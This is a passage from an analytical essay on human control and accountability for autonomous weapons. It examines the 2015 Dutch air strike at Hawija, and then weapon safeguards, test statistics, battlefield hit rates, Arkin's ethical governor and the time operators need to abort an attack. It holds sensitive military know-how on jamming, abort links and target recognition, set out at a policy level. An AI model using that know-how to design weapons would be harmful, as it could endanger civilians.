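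This would explain why Verdiesen lists the targeting process in both block 2 and block 4. The process runs continuously over a whole mission. For any one attack, the first four phases and the planning in the fifth come beforehand, only the execution in the fifth takes place during the attack, and the sixth comes afterwards. If block 2 used the same time frame as block 5, it would be empty for conventional weapons too. In that time frame, the Dutch forces have never had institutional oversight of an attack in progress, though someone reading the map might conclude that they have it and would lose it by buying autonomous weapons.

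Block 8 contains an inconsistency. Verdiesen says that most conventional weapons have no feedback loop after launch because they are fire-and-forget. She then says that an autonomous weapon runs its own feedback loop, and illustrates the principle with heat-seeking missiles, which are typical fire-and-forget weapons. A heat-seeking missile has feedback in the engineering sense because it steers by comparing its course with the position of the heat source. However, it has no link through which the crew can correct it, and only that link matters for human control.

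The map also omits a possible gap in block 9. The framework requires people to be able to verify both the weapon's output and the processes behind it, but a battle damage assessment covers only the output. An analyst could establish from photographs that a tractor had burned, but not why the weapon had classified it as an armoured vehicle. An autonomous weapon that kept no record of its decisions would therefore leave a technical accountability gap, however good the damage assessment. Verdiesen defines that kind of gap but does not find one here, apparently because she considers the assessment enough to fill the block.

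The map omits several important controls. It leaves out the legal review of new weapons, although Verdiesen's own example of a faulty drone ends with a weapon review committee. It also leaves out testing and the legal advisers who help commanders apply the laws of war. Block 3 contains only a review for parliament, although after-action reports go to prosecutors, who can start a criminal case. Verdiesen presents the nine instruments as examples, so these omissions matter only when she infers a gap from the map, because an instrument she left out might fill it.

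### Does a fire-and-forget missile have the same gap?

A heat-seeking missile fired at a helicopter corrects its own course after launch, and nobody can call it back. If the block 5 gap means that no one controls the weapon's specific actions, the gap also exists for this missile. Verdiesen fills block 5 for conventional weapons with forward air control, but the controller's power over a fire-and-forget weapon ends when the pilot releases it. A commander has the same kind of power over an autonomous weapon until activation.

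The two cases differ in how much remains undecided at that moment and how much time remains before impact. The missile crew has chosen a specific helicopter, while the commander in the valley has chosen only a class of vehicle, from which the weapon will select an individual one. Little is likely to change around a helicopter in ten seconds, but a column of refugees could enter the valley in two hours. Autonomy can therefore make an old gap much wider. One could measure the gap for a particular weapon by asking how specific the last human decision was and how long before impact someone made it.

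By this measure, some autonomous weapons would have a smaller gap than some conventional ones. A ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles within seconds leaves less time for circumstances to change than a long-range cruise missile flying to a fixed target. But a person has examined the cruise missile's target beforehand, which helps only if the examination was good.

### Hawija: planning the attack

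On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s from a US-led coalition bombed a complex in Hawija, northern Iraq, where the armed group ISIS was building armoured vehicles for suicide attacks. Explosives stored there detonated, destroying or damaging many surrounding buildings. After parliament demanded an inquiry, the government appointed the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager. In a later addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) put the number of civilians killed at 70 or more. *Committee Sorgdrager*, a statement by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives at least 85.

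No autonomous weapon was involved. People had selected the target, and the bombs destroyed it. The case is a useful test of the instruments because nearly all of them were in place.

Planners had calculated the expected harm to civilians in a collateral damage estimate. They classified the attack as "CDE-5 Low", with possibly one civilian casualty by day and none at night. They therefore replaced a plan to use only heavy bombs with a combination of lighter bombs and small precision bombs. The Dutch then moved the attack from nine in the evening to midnight, which the Sorgdrager commission considered careful.

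The method of calculation, however, does not account for secondary explosions. The doctrine required the commander to be aware of them but did not provide for a separate expert assessment. The planners estimated that an attack on a bomb factory would cause no civilian casualties, yet the commission found no sign that anyone had estimated the quantity of explosives inside beforehand.

Representatives of CENTCOM, the American military command for the region, defended the planners. They told the commission that coalition forces had attacked many bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan without causing explosions on this scale, and that they had no information pointing to so much explosive in Hawija. The commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services had failed to notice the quantity of explosives, so it is hard to blame the planners for the size of the explosion. But some Dutch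 officials also claimed that they had allowed for secondary explosions on the basis of earlier strikes, and the commission found that nobody had analysed those strikes systematically. Verdiesen expects lessons to circulate better within the military than between governments and the UN, but at Hawija they had not circulated well within the military either.

The CIA had noted that the attack could cause collateral damage because of the adjacent residential neighbourhood. The Dutch officers who had to approve the attack never saw this remark, which stayed within the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. The commission rejected the suggestion that the Americans had deliberately withheld it, since coalition partners routinely work without seeing one another's sources. According to the commission's addendum, the pilots' summary mentioned home-made explosives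 but not the residential areas.

The Dutch also had neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, although the United States had told them it wanted both. Denmark had both. An intelligence officer could have judged the quality of the information, and a legal adviser could have checked the attack against the laws of war and the Dutch rules of engagement. The commission concluded that the Netherlands had knowingly taken a risk. A lawyer might not have stopped the attack, because they would have worked from the same estimate of zero casualties. Even so, block 4 had written rules but no specialist on site to apply them, and Verdiesen's map would have shown it as filled.

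### Hawija: stopping the attack

The Netherlands had one further safeguard, an officer known as the Red Card Holder, who could refuse an attack on the country's behalf. In November 2019 the defence minister described to parliament "a continuous process of checks and balances, right into the cockpit". She said this officer had watched the operation live and could have called it off at any time.

The Sorgdrager commission found that such missions did not work this way. In close air support, where aircraft help troops on the ground, pilots do examine the target's surroundings shortly before attacking. Hawija was an "air interdiction" mission, which follows a plan made in advance. The pilot usually releases the weapons from a great distance and cannot make out details on the ground, especially at high altitude and at night. The Red Card Holder could follow the mission from Qatar but in principle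 would not intervene, because all planning and decisions were already complete.

Block 5 was therefore almost empty for a conventional strike by crewed aircraft. Two people had the formal power to stop the attack, but neither had information that gave them a reason to. The same could happen with an autonomous weapon if its operator had a working cut-off switch but a poor view of the target. An independent observer in block 2 would have had a similar problem, because nobody in the operations centre knew how much explosive the buildings contained.

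### Hawija: records and reports

The evidence of physical damage was good from the start. The American battle damage assessment of 3 June recorded 136 buildings destroyed and 544 damaged. The commander of the Dutch detachment told the commission that he had considered the possibility of civilian casualties as soon as he saw the pilots' footage of the explosion. He informed his contacts at the defence ministry in The Hague, and they agreed to send an aircraft to collect more information. A Dutch F-16 filmed the town that morning.

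In an assessment from the air, buildings are easier to count than people. Refugees had very probably found shelter in workshops and business premises near the target, and the Sorgdrager commission concluded that it was impossible to establish how many.

The Dutch footage then disappeared for almost ten years. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija began asking for it in early 2021. In November 2022 the ministry replied that the images had shown nothing new, that staff had judged them not worth keeping, and that other data had overwritten them the next day. In March 2025, two months after the commission had published its report, the minister phoned its chair to say the footage had been found at Leeuwarden air base. It showed that the explosion had wiped out much more than the two target buildings and destroyed or damaged parts of the neighbouring residential areas. A defence archive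 had held a searchable copy since November 2024, while the commission was still at work.

The wider mission archive was no easier to obtain. The ministry first supplied a memory stick, on which the commission could read only rows of digits. Four months later it supplied a disc that contained fire-brigade instructions and orders for supplies, but nothing specific about the bombing. The cameras in block 9 had worked, but the commission could not obtain the recordings. A weapon that logged every decision would need an archive as reliable as its logging.

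The Dutch defence ministry recognises only the American battle damage assessment. It disputes that the morning footage was a "second" one, although the commission and some of the ministry's own documents called it that. The commission accepts that the flight did not officially count as an assessment. If the ministry is right, the Netherlands depended on an ally for the main instrument in block 9, as it did for much of the intelligence and for the collateral damage estimate. Verdiesen's map of Dutch instruments does not show which ones another state controls.

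Block 6 failed at the after-action report. After *Jaloud*, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, Dutch commanders had to mention any suspicion of civilian casualties in that report, and prosecutors then had to investigate. The prosecution service explained this to detachment commanders in pre-deployment training. Yet in a letter to the minister, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) repeated its finding that the Hawija report was incomplete on civilian casualties, although the detachment commander had suspected them at once. The ministry began an internal inquiry into whether he had completed the report carefully, fully and truthfully. The minister told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that the outcome would not be made public because the inquiry concerned an individual.

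The report mattered so much because prosecutors had no other dependable source. Ministry lawyers told the Sorgdrager commission that before 2020 the ministry had no separate procedure for notifying prosecutors of suspected civilian casualties, and that at most people assumed someone would do so. The ministry received an American investigation report in January 2016, but no fixed procedure obliged anyone to pass on its contents. The prosecutors learned of the matter late and began their own investigation in 2017.

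### Hawija: what parliament heard

Parliament could impose consequences, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense, but it lacked the facts. For years the government did not report that a Dutch strike had killed civilians in Hawija. The public learned of the Dutch role in October 2019 from journalists at the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. A motion of no confidence followed within weeks, and parliament rejected it. Several statements ministers made before and after the disclosure turned out to be wrong.

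| What ministers told parliament | What the commission found |
|---|---|
| No civilians were close to the target (2018 and 2019). | People lived as well as worked in the industrial zone, and a well-informed detachment should have known this. |
| The ministry began a further inquiry directly after the attack (2018 and 2019). | Staff made a fact-finding visit to Qatar in June 2015. An internal inquiry began only in January 2016, and neither was a formal investigation under the ministry's rules. |
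| The American statistics did not include 70 civilian deaths at Hawija (2019). | The Americans had included them in a published total since April 2017, but an administrative error kept the incident out of the accompanying text until December 2019. |
| Experts had assessed the risk of secondary explosions beforehand (2020). | There was no sign of such an assessment. The two Dutch officers who thought the minister might mean them said they had not made one. |
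| The Red Card Holder approved the attack after consulting a legal adviser (2020). | No legal adviser was involved in the decision. |

In May 2025, Nordkamp and Van Baarle, two members of the lower house, cited the commission's findings in *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording*, a motion that describes the information the cabinet gave parliament as repeatedly incorrect, incomplete and late.

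The post-mission review did not correct these errors. In its May 2016 evaluation of its 2015 missions, which covered the period of the strike, the government assured parliament that legal advisers had been closely involved in targeting and that pilots checked the surroundings again shortly before using a weapon. According to the Sorgdrager commission, neither statement was true of Hawija. The evaluation described how the procedure was supposed to work, even though the ministry already had the American investigation report. A review based on the instruments' official descriptions cannot detect that one of them has failed.

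In July 2020 the armed forces acted on some lessons by revising their standing instruction on operations to make it more explicit that the Red Card Holder should ask for intelligence and for information about the risk to civilians. The ministry also promised to inform prosecutors directly of any suspected civilian casualties. These changes came five years after the attack, and after the Dutch air campaign against ISIS had ended.

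*Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), the report of an internal defence inquiry into another Dutch air strike, in March 2016, gives similar advice. It recommends agreements under which coalition partners would immediately tell the Netherlands about every report of possible civilian casualties from a Dutch strike, and that the ministry consider checking outside sources, such as local news, alongside the usual battle damage assessment. At Hawija, checking the news would have produced a warning by 4 June 2015, the day after the explosion, when Reuters quoted residents as saying that an air strike in northern Iraq had killed dozens of people, including civilians.

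## What can engineers build into the weapon?

The errors at Hawija lay in what people knew and reported. An autonomous weapon adds another source of error, because its software determines which object matches the target, sometimes after the crew has lost contact with it. Engineers can try to make such errors rarer, and they can build in limits so that an error does less damage. It is much easier to verify that a drone turns back at a set boundary than that it never mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

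### Limits before launch

A target profile is a stored description that a weapon compares with what its sensors detect. It can be a radar signal, a heat pattern or the outline of a ship. In newer weapons, it is often a pattern that software has extracted from many labelled pictures. The basic idea is old. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites anti-radar and anti-tank systems already in use, and long-range missiles that can pick out particular ships from a group.

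A narrow target profile prevents attacks on things that do not resemble the target, but not on harmless things that do. The signal of a particular military radar makes a fairly safe profile, since few civilians own anything that emits it. A profile that matches any lorry would be dangerous near a road, because it would include civilian lorries. Profiles also do not capture what is happening to an object, so an armoured vehicle still matches when its crew is surrendering.

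The enemy can also exploit the profile. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, reports that recognition software can recognize decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But it also lists camouflaged targets among those that drones still struggle to track. Both findings may be true at different times because, according to the study, the software needs a constant supply of new battlefield data as the other side changes its methods.

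Limits on area, duration and number of attacks do not require the weapon to recognise anything. An area limit keeps the weapon away from places nobody has examined, but it fails if the weapon miscalculates its position. A time limit stops the weapon from acting on old information, and an internal clock is hard for an enemy to tamper with, but the limit does little if the commander sets it too long. A cap on the number of attacks stops one faulty target profile from causing a long series of wrong strikes, though it cannot prevent the first.

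*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders record such limits in an "advance control directive". The document would state the terrain and weather in which the weapon can operate, the types of mission it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised. This would be useful because a commander could see that engineers had tested a weapon on open farmland and refuse to send it into a town. However, a written directive restrains only the people who read it, so the most important limits should also be built into the software.

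### Why the size of the area matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon is searching for armoured vehicles in a district with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and that it wrongly matches 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it examines to its target profile. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *n* civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
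|---|---|---|---|
| 5 square kilometres | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 square kilometre | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |

The recognition software is the same in both rows, but the commander has reduced the expected number of false matches to a fifth by drawing a smaller boundary. It therefore makes sense to call an area limit a form of control, even though it gives nobody any influence over the weapon in flight.

A longer search also raises the chance of a false match, because more vehicles enter the area. If ten new vehicles enter the single square kilometre every hour, a weapon that searches for two hours examines 40 vehicles instead of 20, and the chance rises from 18 to 33 per cent.

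A cap on attacks gives only limited protection. For example, a weapon might have one warhead and search an area containing one real target, which it always recognises when it gets there. If it examines the vehicles in random order and attacks the first match, it will hit a civilian vehicle before it finds the real target about 37 per cent of the time in the larger area and 9 per cent in the smaller. If the real target has already driven away, the chances go back to 63 and 18 per cent. Out-of-date intelligence therefore raises the risk to civilians even when the weapon can strike only once.

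The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic because real errors tend to cluster. Whatever makes the software misread one white van in the rain will probably make it misread the next. In the extreme case, the software has a 1 per cent chance of misreading every vehicle in the district and otherwise misreads none. The expected number of false matches in the larger area is still one, but 99 missions in 100 would produce none and the other would produce a hundred. A cap on the number of attacks would then be very valuable, and a run of missions without false matches would be poor evidence that the weapon was safe.

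### Checks and abort functions in flight

Everything above assumes that the weapon can determine its position correctly. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so a drone can fly over a town while its software calculates that it is still north of the river. One defence is to compare positions from independent sources. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes drones that find their position without satellites by matching camera images of the ground below with stored maps. If the camera and the satellite receiver give different positions, the weapon can turn back. Camera matching can also fail, because snow, smoke or heavy shelling may make the landscape look different from the map.

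The balance between navigation systems and electronic warfare also keeps changing. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) attributed that year's improvement in accuracy to upgraded satellite navigation. Errors have more time to build up on long flights. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that on a 200-kilometre flight without an operator, a system error could cause a drone to endanger friendly forces or civilians.

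Sensor checks during the approach are supposed to catch a wrong match before impact. The software can require several consecutive images to agree, or a second sensor to confirm the first, and abort the attack if its confidence drops. But the check usually relies on the same software that made the match. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes combat footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. This error was harmless, but it shows that a weapon can hit the wrong thing even when a person has chosen the right target.

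An abort link lets the crew stop an attack when they learn something new, such as the arrival of an ambulance. But armed forces often add autonomy because they expect to lose that link. *Stop Saying "AI"* treats this as a distinct use of artificial intelligence, in which the weapon takes over when direct control breaks down. A Ukrainian deputy minister said at a forum covered by Janes that operators in Ukraine typically select the target 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to operate. The abort link is therefore most likely to fail during the part of the flight that the software controls.

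A drone can lose contact with its crew even without enemy interference. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes turn its antenna away from the satellite, so a crew could lose the ability to abort during the final dive. Even a working link would leave little time to abort, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

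Engineers must therefore decide what the weapon does when it loses its communications link. If it returns or destroys itself, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and an army that bought autonomy to overcome jamming will not want that. If it carries on, nobody can call it off. A reasonable compromise is to let the weapon continue only towards an object that a person selected before the link failed, and to make it break off if it loses that object. This keeps much of the military benefit and would prevent the more dangerous behaviour of searching for a replacement target with nobody watching.

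Self-destruction and automatic disarming are meant to reduce the danger from live warheads left in fields and weapons that the enemy could capture. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, drafted rules for a "safety switch" that illustrate how hard the details are. One rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move or that civilians have captured. Others destroy it if it can no longer move or if hostile forces have captured it. To apply these rules, the weapon must distinguish civilians from hostile forces, which is the same recognition problem that the safeguard was meant to contain. An immobile weapon would also trigger both disarming and destruction. When rules conflict, the draft has the weapon cancel all the actions and wait for new data, so as written it might do neither.

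### Records

Engineers can build in a protected log for reviewers to examine after an attack. It should contain the sensor data, the label and confidence the software gave to each object, the commands the weapon received, its calculated position and the exact version of its software. Each entry can carry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if anyone later alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Musandu describes a similar design, in which the weapon creates a time-stamped record every time it senses a target. The record includes the target's characteristics, its classification as hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, and the other targets nearby. A copy goes to a command module.

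A log prevents the technical accountability gap, in which nobody can retrieve the reasons for a strike, but it does not prevent the strike itself. The log can also be wrong or incomplete. If an enemy has spoofed the weapon's position, the log will contain the false position. If the designers stored only a summary, an important detail may be missing, as in Verdiesen's example of the averaged confidence scores.

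The most basic problem with keeping records is that many of the drones now in use explode on impact and destroy their own memory. The data must therefore leave the drone before impact, over a link that the enemy is jamming. A sturdy recorder could survive, but it would add weight and cost to a weapon that armies buy because it is cheap. Engineers can partly solve the problem by storing on the ground whatever existed before launch, including the software version, the target profile and the limits, and by having the drone stream compact records until the link fails. Reviewers would then lack only the last seconds, though these are often the ones they most need.

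CSIS notes that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it from a captured drone. The encryption would also prevent an investigator from examining the software unless somebody had kept the keys and had a duty to hand them over.

### What a test can prove

Engineers can test a weapon many times before anyone uses it, but showing that failures are rare takes a surprising number of trials. If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. So about 3,000 failure-free trials allow the maker to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.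 If a single failure occurs, the maker needs roughly 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

Even this would be a modest achievement, because a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 per vehicle would still leave a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match among the 100 civilian vehicles in the earlier example.

The claim also covers only conditions like those of the test. Three thousand trials on a dry range in daylight give almost no evidence of how the weapon will perform in a snowy town at dusk. Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but if engineers build the simulated scenes from the same pictures they used to train the software, the test will miss what the training missed. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, fairly distinguishes weapons that can be highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour, such as the ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles,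 from systems built on machine learning, which can be very unreliable.

Software updates add to the problem. Ukrainian companies train small recognition models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly. CSIS presents this as a strength, and militarily it is. But each retrained model is statistically a new weapon, because an update that teaches it to recognise a newly camouflaged tank may also change how it classifies a bus, and the earlier trials cannot rule this out. Nobody fighting a war will run 3,000 live trials after every update. A realistic alternative is to require every new version to pass a test on a fixed set of difficult scenes, including many civilian vehicles, before it is installed on a drone. Engineers must not train the models on these scenes, or a pass will soon no longer show how well a model handles scenes it has not seen.

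Actual trials are much smaller. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a 2026 comparison of seven manufacturers' guidance modules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

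A drone that hits its target only half the time would pass such a test half the time. Even three hits out of three would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the hit rate was above 37 per cent. The trial was a sensible way to quickly reject products that do not work, and it used the same scenario and clear criteria for everybody, but it could not show that any of the modules was reliable. The ministry's description also mentions one armoured vehicle and no civilian traffic, so a pass provides no evidence about false matches.

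### Results from the field

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. These drones are not autonomous weapons by the definition used here, but they depend on the same cameras and recognition software as autonomous weapons, so their record indicates what the technology can do. According to Trench Art, short-range drones received this guidance on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

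The most frequently repeated estimate, which appears in the CSIS study, is that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It is based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, many of whom had an interest in the answer, and it counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. A Ukrainian official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor gave a higher baseline of 30–50 per cent for most units flying by hand, and as little as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official's figure of about 80 per cent for drones with artificial intelligence was a prediction.

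According to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian drone manufacturer told journalists in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", had trouble with moving targets and could not recognise targets from 500 metres. CSIS, by contrast, put the average recognition range in combat at one kilometre. The 2026 trial suggests real progress, since drones from six makers did on a test range what this manufacturer had said drones could not do, but it does not show that they could do it in combat.

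The best-documented case is the HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing. The HX-2 figures below come from three reports. UNITED24 Media reported on a leaked German trial. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* relays the US Army's account of an exercise. *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a POLITICO article republished by ECCI, draws on German defence ministry information that POLITICO saw. The last row covers another company's guidance module, whose first launches RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Le Monde. The right-hand column gives the range of true hit rates that fits each result at 95 per cent confidence.

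| Weapon and setting | Hits | Compatible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| HX-2, German training range | 17 of 17 | 80–100% |
| HX-2, US Army exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |
| HX-2, front line in Ukraine | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
| TFL-1 module, first launches | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |

Helsing replied that the Ukrainian sample was too small for reliable conclusions and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. Fourteen missions are too few to infer a precise hit rate, but they are enough to rule out the rates "close to or at 100 percent" that the company cites from its own trials, at least for those drones under those conditions. If the drone had performed equally well in Lithuania and at the front, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 300 times.

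The reason for the gap is less certain. According to the ministry information, the causes were mostly technical faults, including unstable video and limits in acquiring targets. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* gives the same hit rate but attributes it to Russian jamming. The two explanations may overlap, because jamming can make video unstable. In one set of front-line tests, only a quarter of the drones launched, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*.

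None of these numbers measures how often a weapon attacks the wrong object, which matters most for civilians. Even an accurate hit is a mistake if the target was not what the operator believed it to be. The pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) needed software to hit what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claims that its recognition software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in its video streams, but it does not say how often the software labels a civilian vehicle as enemy equipment, which the calculation in the area example requires. The ministry also reports a tenfold rise in successful strikes with guidance software during 2026, but without the number of attempts, this shows wider use rather than greater accuracy.

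Evidence on weapons that choose their own targets is even more limited. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that in May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist saw Russia fielding drones in groups of up to six that reportedly detect, classify and select targets without an operator's approval. The report describes the drones' capability but doesn't include how often they choose the wrong target.

### Arkin's ethical governor

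All these controls leave the law outside the weapon. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to put some of it inside. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which funded it for three years, according to Communications of the ACM. One result was the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works in four steps:

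1. The sensors label a possible target and attach a degree of certainty. Below a threshold set for the mission, the weapon may not attack.
2. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It then looks for a rule that requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack even though no rule forbids it.
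4. It compares the available weapons and release points, and chooses the combination that should do the least harm to civilians. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though the people in the taxi might die.

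The main objection concerns the first step. Musandu reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's argument that robots cannot distinguish combatants from non-combatants. If he is right, the governor applies the correct rules to people who have been wrongly labelled. A certainty threshold offers limited protection, because recognition software can assign high confidence to a wrong label. Musandu replies that many machine-learning methods exist, but that does not show that any of them works well enough.

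Arkin had a better reply. He treated accurate recognition as an assumption that future research would have to justify. His aim, as he put it in The World (2013), was fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers cause, so the machines did not have to be perfect. This is the right comparison, but it requires the error rates of soldiers and machines in similar situations, which the field results do not provide. Until someone measures both, his reply is a reason for research but not for deployment.

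The prototype was best at applying legal rules that protect places. Hospitals and cemeteries do not move, so planners can mark them on a map beforehand and treat a rule against attacking them as another area limit. Rules about people are harder to apply, because whether someone is fighting, surrendering or wounded can change within seconds and may depend on intentions that a camera cannot record. The prototype only partly automates weighing civilian harm against military advantage, since people must first assign each target a level of importance. The team's figures for how much harm each level would justify were hypothetical.

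The fourth step also fails to account for secondary explosions, as did the planners' method at Hawija. The prototype estimated civilian harm only from the blast radius of the drone's own weapons.

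## What can a human operator supervise?

A human operator may judge better than Arkin's governor whether a soldier is surrendering, provided the weapon can still receive instructions. Verdiesen left open how far operators could supervise such a weapon in flight. That is the part of the block 5 gap that depends on evidence. Accidents and experiments suggest that operators are most likely to supervise well when they handle one slow weapon at a time and have their own view of the target. Armed forces want autonomy largely to act faster, use more weapons at once and keep operating under jamming, and each of these makes supervision harder.

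### What supervision requires

Suppose a munition is flying towards an armoured vehicle when an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle. To prevent harm to the ambulance, the operator needs information, such as a picture that shows it. She needs to understand both the picture and the weapon well enough to recognise the ambulance and know that the munition will not avoid it on its own. She also needs enough time to act, and the authority to call off the attack without first finding a senior officer. Finally, she needs a working means of intervention, usually an abort link, which jamming may have cut.

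Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a similar list for overseeing AI in general. They separate noticing a warning sign from interpreting it correctly, and they count willingness to act as part of an operator's capability. Willingness matters because an operator may have formal authority to abort but expect trouble from her commander for wasting an expensive munition. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

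Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. If each of the five conditions holds in nine attacks out of ten, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59 per cent of attacks (0.9⁵). An army that checked each condition separately might think its operators were well equipped, even though they could not stop about two in five wrong attacks.

### A budget of twelve seconds

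If the ambulance arrives when the munition is 1,200 metres from its target and flying at 100 metres a second, the operator has 12 seconds before impact. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Seconds | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the ambulance | 3 | 900 m |
| Judge whether to abort | 5 | 400 m |
| Transmit the command | 1 | 300 m |
| Divert the munition | 2 | 100 m |

The four steps take 11 seconds, which leaves one to spare. If the munition is less than 1,100 metres away when the ambulance arrives, the operator cannot save the ambulance at this pace. A two-second delay in the video would also make the operator too late, as would a munition flying at 120 metres a second, which would cover the whole distance in ten seconds.

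Judging takes the longest, but commanders can shorten it by deciding some cases in advance. If a standing order required operators to abort whenever a marked ambulance appeared, judging might take two seconds instead of five, and the operator's last chance to act would come at 800 metres. Some of these aborts would be unnecessary, and an enemy who learned of the order could protect tanks by parking ambulances beside them.

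Commanders can also reverse the default, so that the munition breaks off unless the operator confirms the attack near the end of the approach. If the operator is slow or distracted, the result is a lost target instead of a dead ambulance crew. But jamming would defeat this weapon, just as it would defeat a munition that returns when it loses its link. Operators have an easier task with a munition that circles above the area before it attacks, because they can study the scene for minutes and the 12 seconds begin only with the final approach.

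### Several weapons at once

Now suppose the operator watches two munitions on two screens, looking at each for three seconds in turn. If the ambulance appears just after she looks away from that screen, up to three seconds pass before she looks back. That delay raises the total to as much as 14 seconds, which is too long for her to act in time.

Two emergencies at once are worse. Even if the operator notices both within the first three seconds, she finishes judging the first at eight seconds and the second at 13, after the second munition has hit. If each munition has a 5 per cent chance of needing an intervention during its final approach, the chance that two attacking together both need one is only 0.25 per cent. With ten, the chance that at least two need one is about 9 per cent. The real chance could be higher, because a single cause, such as a column of refugees or a faulty software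 update, can affect many munitions at once.

A sensible workload limit would therefore count the munitions in their final approach, not all those in the air. In this example, noticing and judging take eight seconds of the operator's attention, so she might be able to supervise ten circling munitions if they attacked at least eight seconds apart. But they could then no longer attack together to overwhelm a defence, which is one of the main reasons to use many munitions.

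There is little evidence on how many weapons one person can supervise. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators in simulated search-and-rescue missions believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the help of advisory software and 6.83 without it. These figures are the operators' own estimates, and search drones seldom require a decision about someone's life within seconds. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who would supervise armed drones while flying their own aircraft. It warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly labelled a threat. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it would happen.

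### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer helps its crew identify aircraft and missiles. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. They also shot down a British fighter and an American one in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar.

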